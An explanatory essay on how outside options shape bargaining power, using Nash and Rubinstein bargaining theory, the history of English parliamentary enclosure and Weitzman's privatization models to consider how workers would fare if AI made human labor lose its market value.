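# Outside Options and Bargaining Power When Human Labor Loses Market Value

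## What is an outside option, and how does it affect a bargain?

An outside option is what a party to a bargain can get by leaving it. For a worker it may be another job, a plot of land, savings or a public benefit. For an employer it may be another worker or a machine. People with good alternatives can refuse poor terms. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how parties divide what they can only produce together. It offers ways to calculate what the ability to refuse is worth.

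Land has been the most important outside option for much of history, because a family that can feed itself does not need an employer. In England, many rural households lost this independence through enclosure, the conversion of land under shared or customary use into exclusive private property. Colonial governments took it from many others by seizing their land. Most people who lost land could still sell their labor. If artificial intelligence leads to machines doing most or all paid work, labor would lose its market value too. How people fare would then depend on who owns the land and machines needed to live independently, and on whether their refusal to work would still hurt anyone.

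### Nash's solution

The usual starting point is *The Bargaining Problem* by the mathematician John Nash (1950). It considers two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way, and gives negotiation between an employer and a labor union as an example. Nash assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. Each compares any deal with what they would get if the two did not cooperate at all, which is now called the disagreement point.

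Nash then laid down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. The parties should not settle on a deal if another would make both of them better off. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. If they would choose a certain deal from a list, they should still choose it after other deals are removed. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap small possessions without using money. The rule selects the swap that gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, for a product of 60. If Bill also handed over a box, the gains would be more equal, at 8 and 6, but their product would be only 48.

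Money makes the rule simpler. When the parties can pay each other, and each values an extra dollar about the same at any income, the product is largest when both gain the same amount. A later version, which the economist Ehud Kalai set out in 1977, lets the gains differ according to bargaining power. For a worker and an owner of land or machines, the result is:

worker's income = b + β(y − b − π)

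Here y is what the two produce together, b is what the worker gets without a deal, and π is what the owner gets without a deal. The expression in brackets is the surplus, which is how much y exceeds what they would get separately. The worker's share of the surplus is β, which is one half in Nash's original case. The owner receives π plus the rest of the surplus. Labor economists use the same rule for wages. In the standard model, which Hall and Milgrom (2007) describe and then criticize in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, a worker receives the value of being unemployed plus a fraction β of the surplus from the job.

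Suppose y is 100, β is 0.5, and the worker can get 40 from land. The owner could make 20 alone. The surplus is 100 − 40 − 20 = 40, so the worker gets 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 60. The table shows how this changes when the worker loses the land and when machines let the owner produce more alone.

| Situation | b | π | Surplus | Worker's income | Owner's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker has land, owner has few machines | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
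| Worker has lost the land | 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| Worker has lost the land, owner has better machines | 10 | 80 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| Worker has land, owner has better machines | 40 | 80 | none | 40 | 80 |

Losing the land lowers the worker's income by 15, to 45, even though the pair produce as much as before. The surplus grows from 40 to 70 because the worker now has more to gain from a deal, and the owner gets half of the increase. Better machines then cut the worker's income from 45 to 15. A worker who still had land would refuse a deal at that point and live on 40, since the two could earn 120 apart and only 100 together.

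Enclosure lowers b, automation raises π, and land adds more to the worker's income as machines improve. With few machines, the worker gets 60 with land and 45 without it. Land is worth only 15 because a landless worker makes up part of the difference in the bargain with the owner. With better machines, the worker gets 40 with land and 15 without it, so land is worth 25. If the owner can produce 100 alone, there is no deal to make, and the worker lives on 40 with land or 10 without it, so land is worth the full 30. After enough automation, b is nearly all of a worker's income.

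Machines do not always have this effect. Suppose they raise joint output from 100 to 300 and the owner's solitary output from 20 to 220. The worker still adds 80 to what the owner could produce alone, and a landless worker still earns 45. Wages are at risk when y − π, the worker's contribution, falls, and technology can raise production for a long time without reducing it. The calculation treats b as fixed, though automation could change the price of the land and energy that an independent household needs.

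### Patience and the threat to leave

Nash's method gives the terms of a settlement without describing how the parties negotiate it. Rubinstein (1982) modeled the negotiation itself in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. In his model, two players must divide a pie. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counteroffer, with no fixed limit on the number of rounds. Delay leaves both players worse off.

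Suppose that each round of delay reduces the value of the pie to either player by 10 percent. Whoever makes an offer has to give the other player as much as that player could get by refusing and making the next offer. If the proposer's share is x, the other player must receive 0.9x. The two shares add to one, so x is about 0.53. The players settle at once because each can foresee how haggling would end. When the rounds are very short, going first brings almost no advantage, so two equally patient players split the pie almost evenly.

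Players who are less patient do worse. If the worker discounts the future at three times the owner's rate, the worker's share falls to a quarter. The result is even harsher if each player loses a fixed amount every round. Rubinstein proved that the player who makes the first offer then takes everything if they lose less per round than the other player. Hunger and rent are losses of this kind. Hall and Milgrom give the example of General Motors and the United Auto Workers union. Before a dispute, the union builds up a strike fund and the company stockpiles cars, so that each can hold out for longer.

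The ability to hold out is different from the ability to leave. Suppose two equally patient players are dividing 100, and neither earns anything while they argue. One of them could leave for an alternative worth 40. Nash's formula, with 40 entered as b, would give this player 70. But in the alternating-offers game the player gets 50, the same as without the alternative. The threat to leave is not credible, because the other side knows that someone who can have 50 by staying will not leave for 40. If the alternative were worth 60, the player would leave rather than accept 50, so the other side would have to offer 60 but would have no reason to offer more.

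Under what economists call the outside option principle, an outside option affects a bargain only if it is worth more than the share a person would otherwise get. It then sets the minimum that person will accept. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this principle against the older practice of putting the outside option directly into Nash's formula, and found that the principle predicted the bargains better.

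The principle creates a difficulty for the worked example. If neither side earns anything during a dispute, the worker and owner split 100 evenly as long as both alternatives are worth less than 50. Losing the land, which lowers b from 40 to 10, would then not change the worker's share. Whether it does depends on whether the worker can use the land during the dispute or only after quitting. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's survey of the field, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), distinguishes what the parties receive during talks from what they receive if one of them quits for good. Income during the dispute belongs in Nash's formula, while income available only after quitting sets a minimum for that party's share.

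A worker can take a job in another town only after quitting, but a vegetable garden, a cow or a regular cash payment that does not depend on employment supports a household during a wage dispute as well as after it. On this reasoning, a modest plot of land can raise pay when an outside job offer of the same value would not. The machines that raise π also keep running during a dispute, which makes it easier for the owner to wait.

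Automation makes the choice between the two theories less important. Suppose again that the owner can produce 80 alone, and treat both alternatives as available only after quitting. The owner would leave for 80 rather than accept 50, so the owner gets 80, leaving a landless worker 20, compared with 15 under Nash's formula. A worker with land worth 40 refuses and lives on 40 under either theory. Economists who disagree about whether land raised wages in the past could therefore agree that land would matter a great deal once machines can do most of the work.

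The outside option principle also depends on how people negotiate. It assumes that a player who wants to leave must first hear the other side's offer, which gives the other side a last chance to improve it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that the result changes if a player can leave as soon as the other refuses an offer, for example by hanging up the telephone. Several outcomes are then possible, and in some of them a take-it-or-leave-it offer works. The theory's exact predictions also largely failed when Kahn and Murnighan (1993) tested them in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, which varied the players' outside options, the cost of delay, the risk that talks would end and who went first. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory allowed, and players who had one seemed to expect this. Behavior did tend to shift in the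 direction the theory implied, so the theory is more reliable about direction than about exact amounts.

An outside option may also fail to help if the other side cannot check that it exists, since anyone can claim to have a better offer elsewhere. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) proves that, in a broad class of cases, no procedure can both guarantee an efficient result and give people more on average for having a better private alternative. In this respect, land that an employer can see is a better outside option than a job offer that only the worker knows about.

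### The disagreement point and the pre-AI baseline

A bargain that leaves both sides better off than no bargain may still leave one of them worse off than in the past. The landless worker in the example earned 45 before the owner had better machines. This is the worker's pre-AI baseline, meaning how well off the worker was before AI. Afterwards, the worker can have 10 without a deal or 15 with one. Accepting 15 is sensible, and both parties gain compared with having no deal, but the worker has still lost two thirds of the earlier income. Bargaining theory gives people a reason to expect at least their disagreement point, but not their baseline.

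In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) applies this distinction to a model of humans bargaining with AI. In the model, a deal that both sides accept without a fight can leave humans poorer than before AI existed.

The gap can widen if one party can harm the other. Nash's 1950 article assumed that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, but Nash dropped this assumption in 1953. In the later model, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe it, each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and these threats determine the disagreement point. Suppose the owner of the machines can buy up nearby land and water if there is no agreement, which would leave the worker with 5 to live on instead of 10. The worker's income under the deal falls from 15 to 12.5, even though the owner never buys anything.

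Threats can also help workers. If they could disrupt the machines and cut the owner's income without a deal from 80 to 60, a worker with an outside income of 10 would get 25 instead of 15. Nash's model assumes that both sides can commit to carrying out such threats. This is a strong assumption, since disrupting the machines may be dangerous or expensive for the workers too. A threat they would not carry out should not influence the owner.

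### Many workers and many employers

Most people negotiate in a labor market that has other workers and more than one employer. In a competitive market, where there are many of both, no individual has much power over the wage. Outside options still matter because they affect how many people offer their labor.

Suppose employers in a district of 100 people hire until one more worker would add less to output than the wage. This added output, called the marginal product of labor, falls as employment rises, from 60 with 60 workers to 40 with 100. Forty residents have land that gives each a living worth 70, so they stay on it. The other 60 take jobs, and the wage is 60. If the forty lose their land and have only 10 each to fall back on, all 100 people look for work and the wage drops to 40. The former landholders lose 30 each, and the other 60 people lose 20 each, although they never had any land.

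When a worker loses the land, that worker bears the loss in a one-to-one bargain, but in a market part of it spreads to everyone who does similar work. By the same logic, a policy that gave some people a good alternative to employment could raise pay for others who did not receive it, but only if the alternative were good enough for people to use. If the forty had held land worth only 30 each, they would all have taken jobs at a wage of 40 anyway, and losing the land would not have changed the wage. This resembles the outside option principle, but the reason here is the number of people who show up for work, not the credibility of anyone's threat.

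Competition has a more severe effect when it is on only one side of the market. The survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein includes the case of a seller with one object and two buyers who value it equally. Standard theory puts the price at the buyers' full valuation, so the seller takes all of the gain. Similarly, suppose an owner has one job to offer and two identical workers could each live on 10 without it. Each would rather work for 11 than go without the job, so they underbid each other until the pay is close to 10, whereas the landless worker who faced the owner alone in the earlier example earned 45. Mohseni obtains the same result for groups of people who supply something that AI needs: if the AI can buy it from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff. People who are needed as a class therefore gain little from being needed if they compete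 with one another, unless they can act together.

### Exit and voice

People can also try to improve their terms without leaving. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman called it "exit" when members or customers leave an organization that has disappointed them, and "voice" when they stay and press for change through complaint, protest or political action. Quitting a job is exit, while joining a union or voting for a higher minimum wage is voice. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that he meant the book to persuade economists that voice can complement exit and sometimes replace it.

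Later scholars have disputed how much voice can achieve without the option to leave. *Taking Voice Seriously*, an article on the book's influence, criticizes recent models in which a government listens only to people who could leave. One example from those studies is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market and could count on low taxes on invested capital because it could move its money abroad. The article argues that people with no way out have the strongest reason to organize. If a government multiplies the price of water, for example, people can't stop drinking it, so they become more likely to protest. People who could leave with moderate difficulty may neither leave nor protest, because leaving is too hard for most of them and the possibility of it weakens their will to organize. This case for voice is strongest where rulers need the public's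 votes, taxes or information about how their policies are working.

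## What did English villagers lose through enclosure?

In the English villages that still had common land in 1750, a household could make part of its living without an employer. The farmland there usually lay in three very large open fields. Farmers held narrow strips scattered across all three, and villagers decided together what to plant and when animals could graze. After the harvest, people with common rights turned their livestock out onto the stubble. Villagers also grazed animals on common meadows and pastures and on rough ground known as waste, where they cut turf and furze for fuel and dug clay and stone for building. Many families also gleaned, gathering the grain that harvesters had left behind.

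Landowners had been enclosing land like this for centuries. *Parliamentary Enclosures* (Turner, 1986) cites one estimate that 45 percent of England was already enclosed in 1500. Until about 1750 most enclosure was by private agreement, but landowners then increasingly turned to Parliament. In two bursts of about 20 years each, during the 1760s and 1770s and during the wars with France that began in 1793, acts of Parliament enclosed 18 percent of England's land, or nearly six million acres. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) counts 5,383 acts in all. *ArcGIS shapefile of Parliamentary Enclosures in England, 1606-1902* (Satchell and Boothman, 2017) maps 4,883 parishes where land was enclosed this way. The acts covered more than half of Oxfordshire, Northamptonshire and Cambridgeshire in less than a century, but had little effect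 in the southeast and southwest, where few open fields were left.

### How Parliament enclosed a parish

A parish was the basic unit of local government and usually covered a single village. Enclosing a whole parish required every landowner to agree, unless Parliament passed an act allowing the owners of most of the land to overrule the rest.

The process began with talks among the landowners. Those in favor hired a lawyer to draft a bill, held a public meeting and posted their petition on the church door for three summer Sundays. They then sent the petition to Parliament with a list of every landowner in the parish, the value of each holding, and whether its owner was for, against or neutral. The owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value normally had to consent, though some bills passed with less before Parliament set the first official threshold, two-thirds, in 1836.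 A committee of mostly local members of Parliament checked the bill against a long list of procedural rules and heard objections, and then both houses voted. About a fifth of bills failed, often for breaking one of these rules.

Consent was counted by the value of the land people held, which gave a few large owners control. *Wealth Inequality in Pre-industrial Rural England* (Kumon, 2021) uses records of 304 enclosures in five counties to estimate that the owners of 80 percent of the land were typically between a third and 45 percent of the people who held land or legal rights in it. In the average Yorkshire case, this was about seven people. Households with no land were not listed.

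Once the act passed, commissioners, usually three of them, took over. Often the lord of the manor chose one and the majority of other landowners, again by value, chose another. The third represented the tithe owner, who was entitled to a tenth of the parish's farm output. The commissioners had the land surveyed and held meetings where people came to prove their rights. They then divided the land into compact private plots, laid out new roads and abolished the common rights. People with a recognized legal right received a plot, known as an allotment, in exchange, but those whose use of the common rested only on custom often received nothing. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, more than three years passed between the first meeting and the final award.

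Historians who have studied the enclosure commissioners have found little corruption, but the historian E. P. Thompson called enclosure "class robbery", arguing that property owners had written the rules. In Barton-upon-Humber, Lincolnshire, three families who had pushed for enclosure owned 63 percent of the parish afterwards.

The landowners also had to pay for the lawyer, the survey, the commissioners, the roads and the fences, roughly in proportion to the size of their holdings. Historians once put the cost at £2 or £3 an acre. Turner argues that it could reach £12 with fencing, and Heldring and colleagues treat £12 as a low estimate of the average. At that price, the owner of 20 acres owed £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. Owners had to pay when the enclosure took place, and those who could not borrow had to sell. According to Turner, 30 to 50 percent of landowners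 in Buckinghamshire sold up within two or three years of enclosure, compared with normal turnover of less than 20 percent per decade.

### What common rights were worth

Much of what people took from the common was never sold, so its value is hard to establish. Humphries (1990), in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, used sales of common rights or products of the common where they could be found, and otherwise the market prices of similar goods. Cows were especially valuable. Four reports from around 1800 that Humphries used put a cow's yearly produce at between £7 and £10, or about half of what a male laborer earned. Tan (2002), in *‘The Bull Is Half the Herd’*, calculates that £3.25 to £6.25 of this remained after subtracting the cost of winter hay and the value of the grazing right.

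Farm accounts also suggest that grazing rights were valuable. Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, estimated that a farmer would pay about six shillings (at 20 shillings to the pound) more in yearly rent for land with the right to pasture one sheep on the common. This is close to the 5.8 shillings of profit farmers reported making from each sheep kept there. If overgrazing had ruined the commons, as critics of shared land often assume, farmers would have paid nothing for the right to use them.

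Women and children did most of the work of using the common, looking after animals, gathering fuel and gleaning. With hard work, a family could glean enough grain for its bread through the winter. A mother could fit these tasks around child care and combine several of them over the year, which few paid jobs allowed. Women's paid work also brought in little. Humphries cites average earnings of £5.20 a year in four southern counties in 1801–5, less than the value of one cow's produce. When a family lost the common, it lost much of what the wife and children had contributed and relied more on the husband's wage. Humphries argues that this changed women's economic position within the family as well as the family's position in relation to employers.

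Some employers and agricultural writers disliked the commons because they made laborers harder to manage. Plymley, who reported on farming in Shropshire, complained that the commons gave laborers "a sort of independence" that led them to miss many days of work. He also thought that a laborer's daughter would be better employed as a servant than at home milking the family cow. Robert Barclay wanted farmers to sell hay to laborers who kept cows, because he thought a man who depended on a farmer for hay would "keep more closely by his work."

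These writers may have exaggerated how often laborers stayed away from work, and their complaints don't measure anyone's bargaining power. But they would have had little to complain about if no laborer could afford to turn down a day's pay. A cow on the common could also help support a household during a wage dispute.

### How many laborers had rights to lose?

Humphries established that common rights were valuable to families who used them, but this leaves open how many families did. Shaw-Taylor (2001), in *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat*, pointed out that historians had never shown how many laborers could graze animals on the common, and documented laborers' rights in ten settlements in the south and east Midlands. Most laborers there had no common rights before enclosure and already depended on wages, so abolishing common rights could not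 have made them dependent.

Ten villages cannot represent all of England, although they lie in the region where Parliament enclosed the most land. In Kumon's figures for 229 enclosures, 40 to 50 percent of households in most of the counties studied held neither land nor legal rights in it, compared with only 13 percent in Cumbria. These figures cover everyone in the parish, including farmers and tradespeople, so they are consistent with most laborers having no rights.

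Laborers who gathered fuel or grazed a cow on the common by custom, rather than by legal right, do not appear in enclosure awards or land tax returns, as the historian J. D. Chambers noted. Kumon accepts an earlier finding that these customary uses were worth little, while Humphries considers them an important part of poor families' incomes. Neither counts of legal rights nor prices can settle this disagreement, because customary users held no legal rights that could be counted or sold.

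The historian J. M. Neeson's 1993 book on commoners is better supported, because it also covers people who did own something. Neeson compared Northamptonshire parishes before and after enclosure with parishes that stayed open over the same period. The number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in the enclosed parishes and did not change in the others, as Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2022) report in an earlier version of their paper. A general decline of small farming is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. Shaw-Taylor's result does not contradict this, since many small landowners were not laborers.

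The evidence best fits a village where a minority of the poor had valuable common rights and the majority had few or none. Enclosure directly harmed that minority the most. The rest could also lose if former commoners began competing with them for work.

### Why a small allotment did not replace the common

By the 1790s several prominent landowners and agricultural writers were worried about the loss of cottagers' cows. They proposed giving each family about three acres so that it could keep one again. Yet many villagers who had enough land gave up their cows. The agricultural writer Arthur Young found cottagers at Baldon in Oxfordshire who still had two to four acres each but no longer kept cows. At Barton Mills in Suffolk, owners who received 20 to 25 acres of good land at enclosure sold entire herds.

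Tan explains this through cow breeding. A cow gives milk only after she has had a calf, so her owner also needs a bull. One bull could serve about 20 cows, and keeping one for a single cow would have been ruinously expensive. In open-field villages, local rules required certain landowners to provide a bull for the common herd for free. Village juries enforced this, and in 1740 the landholder Robert Ekins had to pay a fine of more than 13 shillings for not providing one. Village officers also chose good bulls and kept out poor ones. Because a herdsman kept the animals together during the mating season, a cow had about four chances to conceive.

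After enclosure, a cottager usually had to hire a bull. Tan estimates the cost at about 11 shillings a visit, and some bull owners charged twice as much. The cottager also had to judge when the cow was in heat, which farmers still find difficult. Tan assumes that about two in three cows calved each year on the common, but only one in two when the cottager hired a bull once. On these assumptions, the average expected profit from a cow fell from £2.48 a year to £1.17. Hiring a bull often enough to match the chances of conceiving on the common would have cost £3.24, which was more than almost any cow could earn back.

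Tan's figures are much lower than the earlier ones because contemporaries assumed that every cow calved every year, while Tan assumes that two in three did. The two-in-three rate is a rule of thumb, based on scattered records in which the rate varied widely. But even £2.48 was close to seven weeks' wages, or 14 percent of a laborer's annual income.

An allotment could make up for this if it was large enough. From the rise in land rents after enclosure, Tan calculates that a family needed about 6.4 acres for each cow it gave up, or 3.4 acres for each cow it kept. Calculated from farm profits, the requirement for a lost cow was about 5 acres in areas of heavy cropland and 25 acres in light cropland. In pasture areas, farm profits did not rise, so no amount of land would have been enough. Most cottagers whose rights the commissioners recognized received two or three acres at most, and often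 less than one.

Aston-by-Budworth in Cheshire provides some support for Tan's explanation. After part of its common was enclosed, the landlord provided a shared pasture with a bull for £1 per cow. Of Aston's 47 cow keepers, 21 had three cows or fewer, while neighboring Crowley, which had no such pasture, had only three farmers with herds that small. This compares only two villages, and the cost of fencing probably also led many small owners to give up their animals. Still, cottagers' independence depended on shared services as well as land, and the commissioners' awards replaced only the land.

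### Did enclosure raise output or redistribute income?

Supporters of enclosure argued that it produced more food. In 1808 Young described two neighboring parishes in Cambridgeshire with the same soil, separated only by a hedge. The enclosed one produced 24 bushels of wheat per acre and the open one 16. Two parishes are too few to show much, but a larger comparison between parishes that petitioned Parliament for enclosure and those that didn't could understate its effect. Parishes chose whether to petition, and many of those that never did had already enclosed much of their land privately.

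Heldring and colleagues address this problem by using differences in how strictly parliamentary committees treated petitions. Committee members usually came from the area, so neighboring parishes would have faced similar committees. For each parish, the researchers calculated the share of petitions that succeeded among the 350 nearest other parishes. A high success rate nearby made a parish more likely to enclose, and it was unrelated to the parish's earlier wealth, population or suitability for wheat. If the nearby success rate affected farming only through enclosure, the researchers can use it to estimate the effect of enclosure.

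"The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures" examines farming outcomes in about 3,641 parishes, of which Parliament had enclosed 1,163. It estimates that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent and the Gini coefficient of land values by 0.22, from an average of 0.74. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from zero, where everyone owns the same amount, to one, where one person owns everything. Enclosed parishes also grew more turnips, which restored the soil, and had better roads.

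The yield figure has a wide margin of error, from about 8 to 82 percent, and applies only to parishes where a petition's chances of success could change the decision to enclose. For all parishes, the estimated average effect is 75 to 78 percent smaller, or roughly 10 percent. The result holds when the researchers exclude the nearest 100 parishes from the local success rate, but falls to zero when they exclude more. As a separate check, they tracked rents on individual charity-owned plots and found that enclosure raised them by about a quarter, which by a standard method implies a productivity gain of about 7.5 percent. Enclosure probably increased output, but the average gain was likely well below 45 percent.

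The inequality figure also needs careful interpretation. It covers only people who owned or rented a plot, so it leaves out laborers with no land. An increase of 0.22 would take an average parish to 0.96, close to the maximum.

Allen had reached a very different conclusion about output, finding that open and enclosed farms were about equally efficient after allowing for differences in climate and common rights. He used accounts of 231 farms that Young visited between 1768 and 1770 to calculate what was left of each farm's revenue after paying for labor, animals, seed and equipment. On open farms, landowners received only about a third of this surplus in rent. After rent and taxes, farmers kept £1.22 an acre on open farms, compared with £0.24 on enclosed farms. Allen concluded that landowners gained from enclosure mainly because it let them cancel old leases and charge higher rents, which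 moved income from tenants to landowners.

Only 27 of the 231 farms were fully open, and none of those was on the heaviest clay, where enclosure may have helped more. Allen compared farms at one point in time, some of them on land enclosed long before, while Heldring and colleagues tried to estimate what an act of Parliament changed. They disagree about how much output grew, but both found that enclosure shifted wealth or income toward larger owners.

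Neither study measures the losses of the poorest villagers. The farmers who lost income in Allen's data were substantial tenants, with open farms averaging 247 acres. The accounts of those farms do not record cottagers' losses, such as the loss of a cow.

### Did enclosure drive people off the land?

In 1911 the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond argued that enclosure had destroyed small farmers, cottagers and squatters as classes. Chambers disputed this in a 1953 article, and his view became the standard one for a generation. He argued that the number of small owners rose after enclosure, that hedging and ditching created work, and that people moved to the towns because the rural population had grown faster than the number of jobs.

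Turner found serious weaknesses in this argument. The number of landowners rose because enclosure turned common rights into small plots, whose recipients were counted as landowners for the first time. Many soon sold their plots. Most fencing and ditching work was temporary, and before 1780 much enclosed cropland became pasture, which needs fewer workers. *Parliamentary Enclosure and Uprooted Labor* adds that Chambers had too little evidence to show that the growing population of enclosed villages found work on rural improvements. Turner still agrees with Chambers that population growth was most likely the main cause of the movement to towns, and that enclosure made it easier.

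Later work on migration supports this middle position. In 1978, the economic historian N. F. R. Crafts found a small positive association between enclosure and emigration across counties. Heldring and colleagues used the 1851 census, which recorded where people were born and where they lived. They found that enclosed parishes were 3 percentage points more likely to be among the 5 percent of parishes that sent the largest share of their migrants to the industrial north. That difference is large relative to 5 percent, but proximity may explain part of it, since most people did not move far and many enclosed parishes were near the northern factories. Migrants from enclosed parishes were also no more likely than others to work in manufacturing. This evidence only partly supports Karl Marx's claim that enclosure supplied the factories with workers.

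People could also lose their independence without moving. A cottager who sold their cow and took more days of farm work in the same village would not count as a migrant, but would have a weaker outside option. Even if Chambers is right about why people left the countryside, enclosure could still have weakened the position of many who stayed.

There is much less evidence about wages. Heldring and colleagues mainly report results for yields, rents, land ownership, employment and migration, not what laborers earned. The effect on wages probably varied from place to place. Where farmers turned cropland into pasture, they needed fewer workers just as more people needed work. During the French wars, enclosure often led farmers to plow new land, which would have increased the demand for labor. A family that lost income from the common could become poorer even if its wages did not change.

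### Poor relief in place of common rights

The English poor also had a legal right to subsistence, and about 10 percent of the population received public relief by the early nineteenth century, according to Clark and Page (2000). Each parish paid for its own poor through a tax on local property. Boyer finds that spending per person, adjusted for prices, more than doubled between about 1750 and 1803. Relief spending rose from 1 percent of national income to a peak of 2.7 percent.

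The rise coincided with parliamentary enclosure, but also with rapid population growth and, from the late 1790s, steeply rising grain prices, so the totals alone cannot show how much of it enclosure caused. Contemporaries did see a connection. In the village of Drayton in the 1740s, the officials who administered poor relief also had to provide the common bulls. Tan suggests that large landowners had a reason to share their bulls because it cost them less than supporting more poor families through taxes. After enclosure, Young and others argued for giving cottagers land partly by calculating how much it would save in relief.

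Poor relief replaced part of what the common had provided, because it gave a household something to live on without a job. But a commoner with a legal right to graze a cow could do so while working for wages, and did not need anyone's approval each year. A poor family had to apply to the parish for relief, and the landowners and farmers who paid much of the tax that funded it also employed the local laborers. Since 1723, parishes had been able to refuse relief to anyone who would not enter a workhouse, although most recipients continued to live at home.

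Critics of relief, including the economist Thomas Malthus, said it encouraged idleness, much as Plymley had said of the commons. In 1834 Parliament introduced a harsher system, and payments to the poor fell. Parliament had given some land to people whose legal common rights it abolished, but people who lost relief received nothing in exchange.

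## How can enclosure raise output and leave workers poorer?

English enclosure probably raised farm output while moving income toward larger owners. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman proved that workers lose when open land becomes private without compensation to them, even if the land is then used more productively. They lose because each worker on open land takes home an equal share of everything it produces, while a private owner pays a worker only what one more worker adds to output.

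### Average and marginal product

Suppose anyone may work on a piece of land, and L people working there produce 20L − L² in total. Each takes home the average product, 20 − L, which falls as the land becomes more crowded. These people could also work elsewhere, where some would earn more than others. The first would come to the land for almost nothing and the tenth for an income of 10, so it takes an income of L to attract L workers. People keep arriving until they would earn no more on the land than elsewhere, which happens when ten workers earn 10 each.

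A private owner hires workers until the marginal product, 20 − 2L, falls to the necessary wage, L. This happens at 6.67 workers, counting part-time workers as fractions.

| | Open access | Private ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on the land | 10 | 6.67 |
| Income per worker | 10 | 6.67 |
| Output of the land | 100 | 88.9 |
| Workers' gain over their alternatives | 50 | 22.2 |
| Owner's rent | 0 | 44.4 |
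| Total gain | 50 | 66.7 |

The land produces 11.1 less under private ownership, but the people who leave it produce 27.8 more elsewhere, so the total gain rises by 16.7. Open access was inefficient because the last workers to arrive added almost nothing to output and lived on a share of what the others could have produced without them. But the private owner collects 44.4, of which 27.8 comes out of the workers' gain. The owner could repay them in full and still be ahead by 16.7, but nothing in the market requires it. Weitzman concluded that workers without property may have good reason to oppose private ownership unless they get a "specific kickback."

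The result does not depend on these numbers. *The distributive impact of privatization*, from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, proves it with one diagram. If average product falls as more people work the land, marginal product is lower than average product. An owner who pays the marginal product therefore hires fewer people at a lower wage, provided that higher pay attracts more workers. If the state sells the land at full market value and keeps the money, the former users lose even if they are the buyers, because the price equals the value of all the future rent.

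Workers who never used the land can lose too. *Property rights and wages in general equilibrium*, lecture notes from the University of Ottawa, adds a manufacturing sector to the model. People who leave the land look for factory jobs, which lowers factory wages and raises profits. Factory owners therefore have a reason to support landowners who want to enclose.

Enclosure can also be profitable when it makes society as a whole poorer. The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1974 that landlords in this kind of model collect more in rent than private ownership adds to output. If lawyers and fences cost 30 in the example, the owner still gains 14.4, but the total gain drops from 50 to 36.7.

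### A model of the English enclosures

Cohen and Weitzman (1975) used this result to model the English enclosures. They wanted to show that Karl Marx could consistently describe enclosure as both economic progress and a disaster for the people it displaced. In their model, medieval lords valued land mainly for the number of men it gave them, and custom fixed what peasants owed. Peasants moved to villages where they could live better, which tended to equalize the average product across villages. Lords later began to treat land as a source of income. By enclosing it, they could send away workers who added less than the going wage and keep the output left after wages as rent.

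Their simplest example has five workers, three in a fertile village and two in a less fertile one, and each gets 6. The marginal product of labor is 0 in the fertile village and 5 in the other. When both villages become private property, one worker moves from the fertile village to the other. Total output rises from 30 to 32.5, or from 6 to 6.5 per person, but the wage falls from 6 to 4, so workers get 20 in total and landowners get 12.5. Output in the fertile village falls from 18 to 16, so a historian who looked only at that village could wrongly conclude that enclosure had reduced total output.

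Cohen and Weitzman also proved that the wage always falls in their model, even though landlords' spending creates new jobs in building, crafts and services. If at least one village keeps as many workers as before or more, its average product has not risen, and the wage is now lower than that average. If every village loses workers, total farm output falls. Even if landlords spent all their rent on hiring workers, total wages could not exceed this smaller output, so each worker would get less than before.

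Enclosing a single village has the same effects on a smaller scale. Some of the people it displaces crowd into villages that are still open, and others settle on poor land that nobody farmed before. Incomes fall everywhere, including in places that have not been enclosed.

Some of the historical evidence fits this account. Cohen and Weitzman found that the price of wool fell relative to grain between 1450 and 1550. They argued that enclosing landlords turned to sheep because sheep needed fewer workers, and that this increased the supply of wool. Many historians had instead attributed the enclosures of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries to rising demand for wool, which made sheep more profitable than grain. Cohen and Weitzman's account also fits the fact that rents rose much faster than wages between the 1530s and the 1630s. But rents did not rise relative to grain prices in that period,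 and population growth could also have raised rents relative to wages.

The model's largest simplification is to assume that nobody can keep a newcomer out of an open village. Cohen and Weitzman cite evidence that medieval peasants moved around more than historians once thought, but they concede that average products tended only roughly toward equality. They also focus on the period before parliamentary enclosure. The many Midlands laborers who had no common rights by the late eighteenth century did not receive an equal share of what the land produced, so they had less to lose from enclosure than the model implies.

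### When people who lose access can gain

Weitzman's result assumes that the only problem with open access is that too many people work the land. De Meza and Gould (1987), in *Free Access versus Private Property in a Resource*, found several cases in which everyone who loses free access ends up better off, even without compensation. This can happen even if the new owners gain monopoly power over what they sell or over the workers they hire. Okonkwo and Quaas (2020) explain in *Welfare effects of natural resource privatization* that the main problem with open access in De Meza and Gould's model is that people deplete the resource. An owner who prevents this can make each worker more productive.

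Fisheries and forests are the clearest examples of how enclosure can raise output. When anyone can fish, nobody has much reason to leave fish in the water to breed. An owner can limit the catch until stocks recover, after which an hour's work brings in more fish. *Conservation and employment creation* (Baland and Bjorvatn, 2013) models this process and finds that employment falls at first but later rises above its original level. Traditional users can then gain overall, even if they own none of the resource.

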